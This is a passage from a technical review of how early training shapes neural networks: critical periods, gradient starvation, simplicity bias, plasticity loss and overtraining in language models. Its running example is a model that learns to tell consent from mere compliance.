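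In normal training, the trace rose steeply at first, then fell while accuracy was still slowly improving. The network was most sensitive to blur around the peak. Achille and colleagues describe the rise as memorisation and the fall as the network discarding redundant connections. They call a network's ability to redistribute its effective connections between layers "information plasticity", and they think the network loses this ability during the fall.

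The changes across layers fit this account. A network trained only on sharp photographs relied mostly on its middle layers. One trained on blurred photographs for 100 epochs relied more on its upper layers, and its middle layers remained underdeveloped after the blur ended. If the blur ended sooner, the balance partly recovered. Upside-down photographs did not disturb the balance, and noise shifted it towards the lower layers. Blur also affected the first layer, although that layer's share of the Fisher information hardly changed. Many of its filters normally respond to fine detail, but after long training on blurred photographs the filters stayed smooth, even with 160 epochs of sharp photographs afterwards.

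These findings show where the damage is, but not that the change in Fisher information causes it. The match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because both curves have a single peak and the experimenters fitted one to the other with three adjustable constants.

A fall in Fisher information also does not necessarily mean that a network can no longer change. Suppose a network has one weight and one input, fixed at 1, and uses the logistic function to give the answer "yes" a probability p. Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If p is 0.99 and the correct answer becomes "no", the gradient that drives learning has size 0.99, close to its maximum, so the network responds strongly to the new data despite its low Fisher information.

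Later studies disagree about whether high Fisher information is good or bad. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) varied when they switched weight decay on and off. Using it from the start gave about 5% error, and waiting until epoch 50 gave about 7%. Networks with a higher peak in Fisher information had better final accuracy (correlation 0.92). In the blur experiments, however, the damaged networks had higher Fisher information. Golatkar and colleagues suggest that too much and too little Fisher information may both be harmful.

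Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, added a penalty on the trace to the training loss. They made networks perform badly by using a learning rate 10 to 30 times too low. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one such network reached 36.9% accuracy, compared with 45.9% at a well-chosen rate. Adding the penalty at the low rate raised accuracy to 49.9%. The penalty helped much less if it began late in training.

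This is better evidence that Fisher information matters early on, although the penalty also has other effects, such as changing how fast a network memorises wrong labels. Jastrzębski and colleagues did not test the penalty on networks recovering from blur. For now, Fisher information is best treated as a sign of the critical period and possibly part of its cause.

### Learning to combine two views

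Some deficits stop a network from learning to combine inputs, even when each input is clear. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, built a network with two input pathways, like a pair of eyes. One pathway received the left part of each photograph, the other received the right part, and later layers combined the two.

In one experiment, the right side was blurred at first. To see which side each unit of the final representation depended on, the experimenters held one input fixed and measured how much the unit varied with the other. They then calculated

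(V<sub>L</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>) / (V<sub>L</sub> + V<sub>R</sub>)

where V<sub>L</sub> is the variance due to the left side and V<sub>R</sub> the variance due to the right. A score of 1 means that the unit responds only to the left, −1 only to the right, and 0 equally to both. Normally, most units scored near 0. After a long enough deficit, nearly all of them responded only to the side that had always been sharp, even after 180 more epochs with both sides sharp. Accuracy fell less dramatically, because one good side was enough to classify most photographs.

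In another experiment both sides were always sharp, but at first they came from different photographs, and the network had to name the object in one or the other at random. It could learn about each side but not about how the two fit together. After long training on mismatched sides, units specialised in one side or the other and stayed that way. The damage was more obvious in a task that depends on combining views, in which a video network had to recognise one of 400 actions from two frames. When the frames came from unrelated videos early in training, final accuracy fell by up to 20%.

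The critical period disappeared when Kleinman and colleagues changed the network's training goal. They hid patches of the two frames and trained the network to fill them in from the visible parts, before fine-tuning it to recognise actions. Mismatched frames early in training then did little harm. The researchers suggest that views compete when the only goal is to predict a label, whereas reconstruction rewards a network for using both. Language models also learn by predicting missing parts of their input, so there is reason to expect less damage in pretraining. The comparison is loose, though, because the experiment did not train a model on text.

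### Finding the end of the period

Locating a critical period by trial and error takes many training runs. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) propose a way to locate it in a single run. Their method uses cosine distance to track the angle between the network's current and initial weights. This distance grows quickly at first and then levels off. With both axes rescaled, the method fits a straight line to the distance over each window of five epochs and marks the end of the critical period when the slope drops below 45 degrees.

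For one ResNet on CIFAR-10, this happened at epoch 24. The experimenters checked the result against 200 full training runs, each of which started with three randomly altered copies of every photograph and switched to one copy at a different epoch. Switching at epoch 24 lowered accuracy only slightly. On five datasets, the method cut training time by 49% to 66% and changed accuracy by −2.4 to +1.0 percentage points.

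However, the method finds the point at which extra copies stop being worthwhile, which may not be the point at which a deficit becomes hard to repair.

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) proposes that each feature has its own critical period, when it forms, rather than the whole network sharing one. This is a conjecture, since the model in the paper's experiment learned only one representation. If it is right, a concept that forms halfway through pretraining would be most vulnerable then, and carefully choosing the earliest data would not protect it.

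### From blurred photographs to moral concepts

The blur experiment and most of its follow-ups used image networks that are tiny compared with language models, and most of those networks learned to predict labels. Blur is also a low-level deficit, because it removes detail that the first layers normally pick up. Moral concepts are high-level, and the results with upside-down photographs and permuted labels suggest that high-level mistakes are easier to correct. If a model can distinguish consent from compliance but swaps the two words, a modest amount of fine-tuning should probably correct the mistake.

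Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) give some support to this view in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They fine-tuned trained image networks one block of layers at a time. Retraining only the last layer worked best when the labels had been reversed. When the photographs were corrupted, retraining only the first block worked best, beating retraining the whole network by almost 3% on average. But this also shows that low-level changes can be easy to learn if the network first trained on good data, so the trouble with blur seems to come from starting with poor data.

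Whether a deficit is low-level or high-level therefore does not reliably predict whether it will last. Random wrong labels and mismatched views both caused lasting damage, even though they left every photograph sharp. Mismatched views are the closest parallel to a failure to learn the concept of consent, because a model could learn about a patient's "yes", understanding and freedom to refuse separately without learning to combine them.

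Early training could also leave a model with a legacy feature, such as treating every "yes" as consent. That feature is useful but flawed, because it gives the right answer much of the time. Features of this kind did the most harm in Igl and colleagues' experiments, so a model with no notion of consent might be easier to teach.

The benefits of good early training may not last either. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) studied networks that could classify a picture by a shortcut, such as its texture. Networks depended on the shortcut less if it was made unreliable early in training, but this benefit quickly disappeared when they were later fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut worked again.

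Pawlak's remedy may be hard to use on a language model, because a learning rate high enough to replace a flawed concept of consent could also erase much else the model has learned.

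## How features learned first keep later ones from being learned

Gradient descent changes a network in proportion to its errors. Once a network has a feature that gives the right answers, it makes few errors from which to learn another. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) describes this effect in a model simple enough to capture in a few equations. The researchers found critical periods even at a constant learning rate, as Achille and colleagues had in image networks.

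### Two pathways to one output

In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so extra layers do not let the network compute anything new, but they do change how it learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that such networks, like ordinary ones, can make little progress for a long time and then improve rapidly.

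Kleinman and colleagues gave their network two pathways, A and B, rather like two eyes. Both receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs. With suitable starting weights, the task splits into features that the network learns independently. Each feature has a target strength S, and the pathways contribute K<sub>A</sub> and K<sub>B</sub> toward it. The network has learned the feature when K<sub>A</sub> + K<sub>B</sub> = S.

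Suppose a pathway has D layers, each with the same weight w for this feature, so that K = w<sup>D</sup>. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and to that weight's effect on the output, which is the product of the other D − 1 weights:

dw/dt = w<sup>D−1</sup> (S − K<sub>A</sub> − K<sub>B</sub>)

A small change in w changes K by Dw<sup>D−1</sup> times as much. Multiplying the two gives Dw<sup>2D−2</sup>, and since w = K<sup>1/D</sup>, the strength of the whole pathway follows

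dK/dt = D K<sup>2−2/D</sup> (S − K<sub>A</sub> − K<sub>B</sub>)

The exponent is 0 for a single layer, so a pathway's current strength doesn't affect how fast it learns. The exponent is 1 for two layers and approaches 2 as depth increases, so with two or more layers, a stronger pathway learns faster. Whatever one pathway learns reduces the error left for the other.

### What a small head start does

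The numbers in this example are a calculation from the equation and do not come from the paper. Both pathways start at 0.01 and the target is 10. An early deficit stops B from learning until A has reached 0.04, and after that both learn normally. The remaining error is the same for both, so it cancels when one rate is divided by the other:

dK<sub>A</sub>/dK<sub>B</sub> = (K<sub>A</sub>/K<sub>B</sub>)<sup>2−2/D</sup>

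At depth 2 the exponent is 1, so both pathways always grow by the same percentage and A stays four times as strong as B. Since the strengths must add up to 10, A ends at 8 and B at 2.

At depth 4 the exponent is 1.5, so dK<sub>A</sub>/K<sub>A</sub><sup>1.5</sup> = dK<sub>B</sub>/K<sub>B</sub><sup>1.5</sup>. Integrating both sides shows that 1/√K<sub>B</sub> − 1/√K<sub>A</sub> stays constant. When the deficit ends, this difference is 1/0.1 − 1/0.2 = 5. When training ends, K<sub>A</sub> is nearly 10, so 1/√K<sub>A</sub> is about 0.317 and 1/√K<sub>B</sub> must be about 5.317. K<sub>B</sub> is therefore about 0.035, which leaves about 9.96 for A.

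| Layers in each pathway | Final strength of A | Final strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.015 | 4.985 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 9.90 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 9.96 | 0.035 |

Without the deficit, both pathways would have ended at 5. Longer training does not increase B, because the error is now zero and so neither pathway changes. New errors would hardly increase it either, as long as A can correct them. If later data raised the target from 10 to 12 in the four-layer network, B would rise only from 0.0354 to 0.0357, and A would supply the rest.

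A head start may also come from uneven starting weights rather than a deficit. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes learning as a race between pathways, in which such weights can let one pathway finish before the other begins.

### Early, middle and late deficits

Kleinman and colleagues simulated pathways of 2 to 13 layers and blocked learning in B for 15 epochs. Blocking it at the start of training shifted the feature towards A, and the shift was larger in deeper networks. Blocking it for as long at epoch 100 had almost no effect.

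They then trained a full network, with four layers of 100 units in each pathway, on a task with features of different strengths. Networks like this learn the strongest features first. A 150-epoch deficit from the start left pathway A with all the features. When the deficit began at epoch 400, it affected only the four weakest features, which the network had not yet learned, and the pathways shared the others equally. A deficit that began at epoch 750 made no real difference. In this model, each feature has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned it. *The Order Is The Message* proposed the same for networks in general. Adding standard nonlinear units gave similar results, except that with one type, the deficit that began at epoch 400 also slightly affected features that were only partly learned.

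Another simulation followed a 1972 experiment in which R. W. Guillery closed one eye of an animal and damaged a small area of the retina in the other. The closed eye later became useful only for the part of the scene that the damaged area had covered. Kleinman and colleagues blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed A's ability to carry the second-strongest feature. B then learned only that feature. B had kept its ability to learn throughout, but A had already eliminated the error that B needed to learn the other features.

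The network as a whole always learned the same mapping from inputs to outputs, so the deficits changed which pathway carried a feature without harming performance. Performance would suffer only if A later became unavailable or misleading, much as a kitten's blindness in one eye shows when someone covers the other.

The imbalance between pathways depends on the learning rate. The equation above assumes infinitely small steps. With larger steps, gradient descent overshoots where the error surface curves too sharply, and it can settle only where the curvature is below 2 divided by the learning rate. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that with more than two layers, the curvature is highest when one pathway carries everything and lowest when the pathways share equally. At a high enough learning rate, one pathway still takes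 over at first, but the network then oscillates and strength moves to the weaker pathway.

Their formula gives a curvature of about 126 for the lopsided split in the four-layer example and 89 for an equal one, so a learning rate above roughly 0.016 would make the lopsided solution unstable. At depth 2 the curvature is 20 for any split between the pathways, so a high learning rate would not favor the equal split over a lopsided one.

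Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in small nonlinear networks. It might partly explain why resetting the learning rate repaired so much of the damage in Pawlak's image networks, although Kim and Lee did not study temporary deficits.

### When old features fit the new data

Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion to test whether early training can harm performance. In this task, a network sees some entries of a grid of numbers and has to fill in the rest. The grid could hold film ratings, with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. The network can fill it in only if a few patterns explain most of the ratings. The grid's rank is the number of independent patterns in it.

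The grids had 100 rows and 100 columns, and the network trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. It trained first on a grid of rank 10, then for 30,000 epochs on a different grid of rank 5. A three-layer network that trained only on the second grid filled it in almost perfectly. Long pretraining on the first grid made the result worse, more so with three layers than with two. Pretraining did not harm single-layer networks, but they could not fill in missing entries with or without it. Networks that switched grids by about epoch 10,000, before they had learned many of the first grid's patterns, did well. So did networks that pretrained on a grid of rank 2 or 5.

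The harm disappeared when the network saw 3,000 or 4,000 entries. Kleinman and colleagues think that old features persist, like Igl and colleagues' legacy features, when they fit the new data well enough. A rough count shows how this could happen. A 100-by-100 grid of rank r has r(200 − r) free numbers, which is 975 for rank 5 and 1,900 for rank 10. A network can come close to matching almost any 2,000 entries by adjusting ten patterns, so its error on the visible entries falls to nearly zero while its predictions for the hidden ones are still wrong. Ten patterns cannot match 3,000 entries by chance, so errors remain until the network learns the right five.

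Early data can do harm even when all of it is correct. In another experiment, the network began with 1,000 entries of the final grid and later received more entries from it. A long first stage made the result worse when the final total was 1,250 or 1,500 entries, but not when the total was much larger. The early entries were too few to rule out wrong patterns, and the few added later did not rule them out either.

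If this result carries over to other networks, training for longer on data that the old features already explain will not produce new features. The later data has to contain enough cases that the old features get wrong that a small adjustment cannot correct the errors.

### Starved gradients and simple features

Language models and most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which depends on the probability p that the network gives to the correct answer. Each example changes the network in proportion to 1 − p. If one feature raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the example then contributes one-fiftieth as much to learning any other feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and showed that the most frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones.

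Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave a stricter definition in *Gradient Starvation*, under which one feature starves another if making the first stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in an idealised, very wide network when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples. The definition concerns the network at the end of training, so training for longer would not remove the effect.

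One test of the effect used handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The digits were red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could not have done better than 75%. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training pictures and 23.7% on the test.

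Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large outputs, which stops a network from becoming very confident based on one feature. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network still used colour, but it had also learned shape, and it usually relied on shape when the two pointed to different answers. This is good evidence that the training data contained the information about shape, though the researchers used the test pictures to choose the size of the penalty.

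A related account is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to favour whichever feature is simplest. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures in pairs, with a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck, so that either half was enough to give the answer. When they shuffled the digits between test pictures, the trained networks did no better than chance, but when they shuffled the vehicles, their accuracy did not change. In artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when more complex ones predicted the label better. Combining several networks or training them on deliberately perturbed inputs did not reliably fix the problem.

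Reliance on one feature can also weaken the representation of another. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on objects whose colour and shape, or shape and texture, always predicted the same label. Linear probes decoded colour more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. The same ranking already held in untrained networks. In some layers, probes for the feature that was harder to decode were less accurate after training than before, because the network could rely on the easier feature.

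### Whether the second feature is missing or outweighed

Later studies show that starvation is often incomplete. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined classifiers that relied on shortcuts such as the background of a picture. The classifiers had often learned the proper features too, sometimes even when the shortcut worked in every training example, but the last layer gave the shortcut too much weight. Retraining only that layer, on data where the shortcut was unreliable, largely solved the problem. By contrast, the networks that relied on shortcuts in Shah and colleagues' study ignored the harder feature completely. Poor behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether a model failed to learn a feature or learned it but gave it too little weight.

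*Freeze then Train* (2022) presents a theory in which networks learn the proper features only if those features predict the labels much more reliably than a shortcut does. When the shortcut was more reliable, ordinary training made the proper features harder to recover afterwards. *Complexity Matters* (2024) similarly finds that a network relies less on a shortcut as it learns the proper feature, provided the shortcut predicts the label only moderately well. With a strong shortcut, reliance remained high even after long training.

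More training may even worsen the problem. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that for one family of problems the bias toward simple features grows stronger late in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new kinds of data, and their image experiments support this.

More data can change which feature a network prefers, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of relying on a feature is then

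L + N × c

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the feature, N is the number of training examples, and c is the number of extra bits per example that its mistakes cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut needs 100 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per example, while the proper feature needs 1,000 and wastes none. The shortcut is cheaper up to 9,000 examples, and the proper feature is cheaper after that. In experiments with coloured digits, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

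With still more data, networks switched a second time, from using the shape of the digit to using small watermarks that predicted the label even better in training but would be useless elsewhere.

Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each amount of data, so their result does not show that a network already relying on a shortcut will drop it when given more data. Matrix completion is better evidence on that point, and the networks in that setting recovered once they saw enough entries. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex features easier to learn later, which would work against starvation, but they did not test this.

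In transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, starvation seems to cause delay rather than permanent loss. A transformer gathers information from earlier tokens in proportion to attention weights that add up to 1. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) shows that the signal for increasing a token's attention is proportional to the attention it already receives, so if punctuation takes nearly all the attention, the token that matters gets almost no signal. When Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on simple computer code and blocked the gradients from symbols such as the equals sign, the model learned sooner which variable a line referred to.

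Zhao and Du also examined checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and found that its updates began to line up steadily with these deeper links at about step 20,000 of pretraining, without any intervention. This fits the pathway model. Punctuation cannot predict which variable comes next, so errors continue until the network learns something that can. By contrast, a shortcut that is nearly always right leaves far fewer errors.

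### A model that takes "yes" for consent

A hypothetical model treats "the person said yes" as consent. Its developers fine-tune it on a thousand medical cases in which every patient who said yes also understood the operation and was free to refuse, so the old feature labels every case correctly. If the model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99, each case produces an error signal of only 0.01, and that signal doesn't favour freedom to refuse over the spoken "yes".

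If we add a patient who says yes because the surgeon has threatened to stop treating her, the model gives the correct answer, "no consent", a probability of 0.01. This one case therefore exerts a force of 0.99, as much as 99 of the others combined. It also separates the two features, because they point to different answers. A patient who agrees with a nod separates them in the other direction.

A few such cases may still not be enough. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, using about 162,000 training pictures, of which 1,387 showed blond men. The network was 94.6% accurate on average but 40.4% accurate for blond men. The cases also need to vary, or the model may rely on something that merely accompanies pressure in the data, as the toy network relied partly on the signed form.

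Labelers may also disagree about whether a patient was really free to refuse, while they will nearly always agree on whether she said yes. The labels could then match the spoken "yes" more closely than they match her freedom to refuse. *Freeze then Train* found that ordinary training damages the better feature in that situation.

How much of this applies to a real language model depends on what it learned in pretraining. If it already represents pressure but gives it too little weight, a small set of well-chosen cases might be enough to correct that, as in the experiments on retraining the last layer. There is some reason to expect that pretraining teaches a model to represent pressure. *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* (2017) argues that a feature is easier to learn the more uncertainty about the label it removes. A yes-or-no label contains at most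 one bit of information, so if the spoken "yes" accounts for 0.9 bits, all other features together can explain at most 0.1 bits. A page of text contains far more information. A story about a patient who was pressured into an operation may continue with a complaint, a lawsuit or a quarrel with her family, and a model that noticed only her "yes" would predict those passages badly.

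## Whether long training makes language models slower to learn

A feature that works well holds back only the features that would do the same job. Long training might have a broader effect and make a network slower to learn anything new, whether a language, a branch of law or the difference between consent and compliance. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and they usually measure it by giving a trained network a new task and a fixed amount of training, then testing how well it does. It differs from catastrophic forgetting because a network could remember everything it had learned and still be slow to learn more.

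### Networks that stopped learning

An early sign of the problem came from warm starts, in which training continues from an existing network. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Ash and Adams in which networks first trained on part of a dataset did worse on new examples than networks trained from scratch on all of it.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave image networks thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly at first. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, and some did worse. A simulated ant-like robot declined even though its surroundings stayed the same. It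 got better at walking for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed every attempt. (A robot's own behaviour affects what it experiences, though, so its training data did change.)

A penalty on large weights kept the image networks learning over thousands of tasks. So did continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of little-used units at every step. The problem therefore comes from the usual training methods rather than from neural networks themselves.

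Researchers have proposed several causes. Weights tend to grow during training, and many networks rescale each layer's output to a standard size. Doubling such a layer's weights leaves its output unchanged but halves the relative effect of an update of a given size. Some units also become almost inactive, which leaves part of the network unused. In transformers, an attention head can put nearly all its attention on a few tokens, or spread it so evenly that no token stands out. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss surface, which becomes flat in most directions before a network fails at a new task. Gradient descent then has little slope to follow.

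### Eight languages in rotation

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge looked for the same decline in language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. The models learned English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle. Some runs lasted 48 cycles, while Constantinescu and colleagues' text models changed language only once. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is unrelated to the other languages, then discarded it.

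During the Vietnamese training, they repeatedly measured the copy's loss on Vietnamese text it had not seen. The area under this curve (AUC) is smaller when a model learns faster. They compared the area after cycle k with the area after the first cycle:

change in per cent = 100 × (AUC<sub>k</sub> / AUC<sub>1</sub> − 1)

For example, if the average loss during the Vietnamese test was 2.68 after the first cycle and 2.72 after a later one, the change would be about 1.5%.

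Larger models at first became better at learning Vietnamese. The area fell by 0.5% for the model with 53 million parameters and by more than 1.5% for the largest. Eventually it rose again in every model. The experimenters took the lowest point of each smoothed curve as the onset of plasticity loss and fitted a formula to the eight results:

T = 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × P<sup>0.8269</sup>

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the onset.

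| Parameters (millions) | Observed onset (billions of tokens) | Onset from the formula (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 22 |
| 12 | 30 | 47 |
| 27 | 80 | 93 |
| 39 | 90 | 124 |
| 53 | 270 | 160 |
| 83 | 270 | 230 |
| 106 | 310 | 282 |
| 314 | 590 | 692 |

According to the formula, doubling a model's size delays the onset by about 77%. Larger models therefore train on more tokens before they decline, but fewer tokens per parameter. The exponent is given to four decimal places, but its standard error is about 0.10, so the data do not rule out an exponent of 1, which would make the onset proportional to size.

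The effect was small. Pretraining on Japanese rather than English raised the area by up to 2%, and such differences between languages often hid the loss of plasticity. For rough comparison, the 106-million-parameter model had 1.2% lower loss on English than the 83-million-parameter model after the same training. A model that has begun to lose plasticity is also still close to its best. The 27-million-parameter model began to decline at 80 billion tokens, but until about 320 billion it learned Vietnamese at least as well as it had after its first cycle.

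Learning also slowed without abrupt changes of language. The experimenters trained the three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, which is closer to ordinary pretraining, and all three eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The model with 27 million parameters fell back to its first score after 475 billion tokens. This figure can't be directly compared with the apparently faster decline under rotation, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens here and after 40 billion under rotation.

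A low learning rate cannot explain the decline under rotation. The experimenters restarted the learning-rate schedule for each language and kept the rate constant after a short warm-up. Resetting the rate repaired much of the damage in Pawlak's image networks but did not prevent the decline here.

None of the proposed causes that the experimenters measured explains the loss of plasticity, though they may be symptoms of it. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model kept losing plasticity without any further rise in inactive units. Average weight size grew in the 53-million-parameter model while it was still improving, and shrank for a time in the 106-million-parameter model as it got worse. Collapsed attention heads became more common in one model and rarer in another.

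### Smaller gains from a second stage

Other evidence of slower learning comes from models that went through two long stages of pretraining. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on general text and then on computer code or mathematics. This formula fitted the final loss best:

loss = A × D<sub>1</sub><sup>−a</sup> × D<sub>2</sub><sup>−(b − c log D₁)</sup> + E

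D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, and the other letters are positive constants. More tokens in the first stage give the model a better start on the second, but they also shrink the exponent on D<sub>2</sub>, so each further token helps less. If, for example, a longer first stage lowered that exponent from 0.20 to 0.15, ten times as many second-stage tokens would remove 29% of the reducible loss instead of 37%.

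Taken literally, the formula implies that a model with less pretraining would eventually overtake one with more. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover but could not clearly distinguish it from noise. However, when they enlarged a model from half a billion to one billion parameters by copying its layers, a model of that size trained from scratch started behind it but eventually overtook it. The enlargement may partly explain this, because the saturation was weaker in models that stayed the same size.

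### Better before fine-tuning, worse after it

Long pretraining can also make a model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it was no better than a fine-tuned checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

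In OLMo-1B, the decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. Models with seven billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion. The result also depended on the task. When the experimenters fine-tuned OLMo-1B to handle images, extra pretraining kept improving its image scores, although some of its older abilities suffered. *EvoLM* (2025) offers weaker support from shorter training runs. It reports that in models with one billion parameters, the benefits of extra pretraining levelled off both after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

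Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage after longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Even when they chose the best learning rate for each new task, very long pretraining eventually made models with 30 million parameters worse at predicting general text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, though worse at the new task itself in only two.

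Researchers disagree about how to interpret overtraining. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat it as a form of plasticity loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue almost the opposite, that overtrained models change too readily and so lose old features as they learn new ones. The results on the six tasks mostly fit this second interpretation, because old abilities suffered more often than new ones.

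Springer and colleagues' mathematical explanation fits it too. They analyse a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the pretraining loss by s². Fine-tuning then moves that feature to the strength f that the new task requires, which raises the pretraining loss by (f − s)². If f is more than twice s, the network would have done better on the pretraining task if it had never learned the feature.

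Suppose s is 1 and f is 3. The feature contributes 1 to the pretraining loss if the network never learns it, but 4 if the network learns it and is then fine-tuned. If f were 1.5, fine-tuning would leave a loss of only 0.25, and the extra pretraining would have been worthwhile. Features learned late in pretraining are the weakest, so they are the most likely to cause this harm.

In the same calculation, longer pretraining helps with the new task. A feature that is at zero when pretraining ends stays there throughout fine-tuning in this idealised network, which leaves an error of f², or 9, on the new task. If pretraining has introduced the feature, fine-tuning can reduce that error to zero. A penalty on moving away from the earlier weights protects old abilities but worsens performance on the new task, as in Constantinescu and colleagues' language models.

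### Why overtrained models are fragile

How much a model forgets depends on how far fine-tuning moves its weights and on how sharply the pretraining loss curves in that direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the approximation

forgetting ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature

The same update therefore does twice as much damage in a model with twice the curvature.

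Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. As in Kim and Lee's networks, a lower rate lets gradient descent settle in more sharply curved regions. Rofin and colleagues found that the estimated sharpness of SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. Fine-tuning also began to cause much more forgetting at that point.

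Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove cause and effect. A falling learning rate also can't be the whole explanation, because all of Springer and colleagues' small models ended pretraining with a learning rate of zero, yet those pretrained for longer were more fragile.

Developers can reduce the fragility. Watts and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter model that had trained on 4 trillion tokens and changed only its midtraining on 50 billion more, using an optimiser that favours weights where the loss stays low even if they shift slightly. The model then forgot 31% less when they fine-tuned it on mathematics. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning, or switching gradually from one to the other, also reduced the damage in OLMo-1B.

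### Weight decay during pretraining

Weight decay pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, and developers of language models commonly set its strength, λ, to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including one in safety.

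Models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter did best after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks when λ was 1.0 during pretraining. With 140 tokens per parameter, the best value was 0.3. The setting that gave the lowest pretraining loss was often not the best for later learning. In the longer runs, the loss was 2.609 with the usual setting, 2.621 with λ at 0.3 and 2.706 with λ at 1.0, yet both models with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

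Han and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Linear probes for sentiment and topic were generally more accurate in models with higher weight decay, which suggests that fine-tuning started from better-organised representations. These models also had simpler attention matrices and overfitted the pretraining text less.

These results are scores after fine-tuning, while Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured learning speed. A model may score higher because it started with more useful features, rather than because it was easier to change. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the usual weight decay of 0.1 throughout, so they did not test whether a higher value would have delayed the decline.

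### Rewards that depend on a model's answers

Training can also speed up later learning. Schulz adapted a design from experiments on learned helplessness, in which two dogs received the same electric shocks but only one could end them. Schulz used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, which played a game of choosing A or B twice. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, and rarely for anything else. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered.

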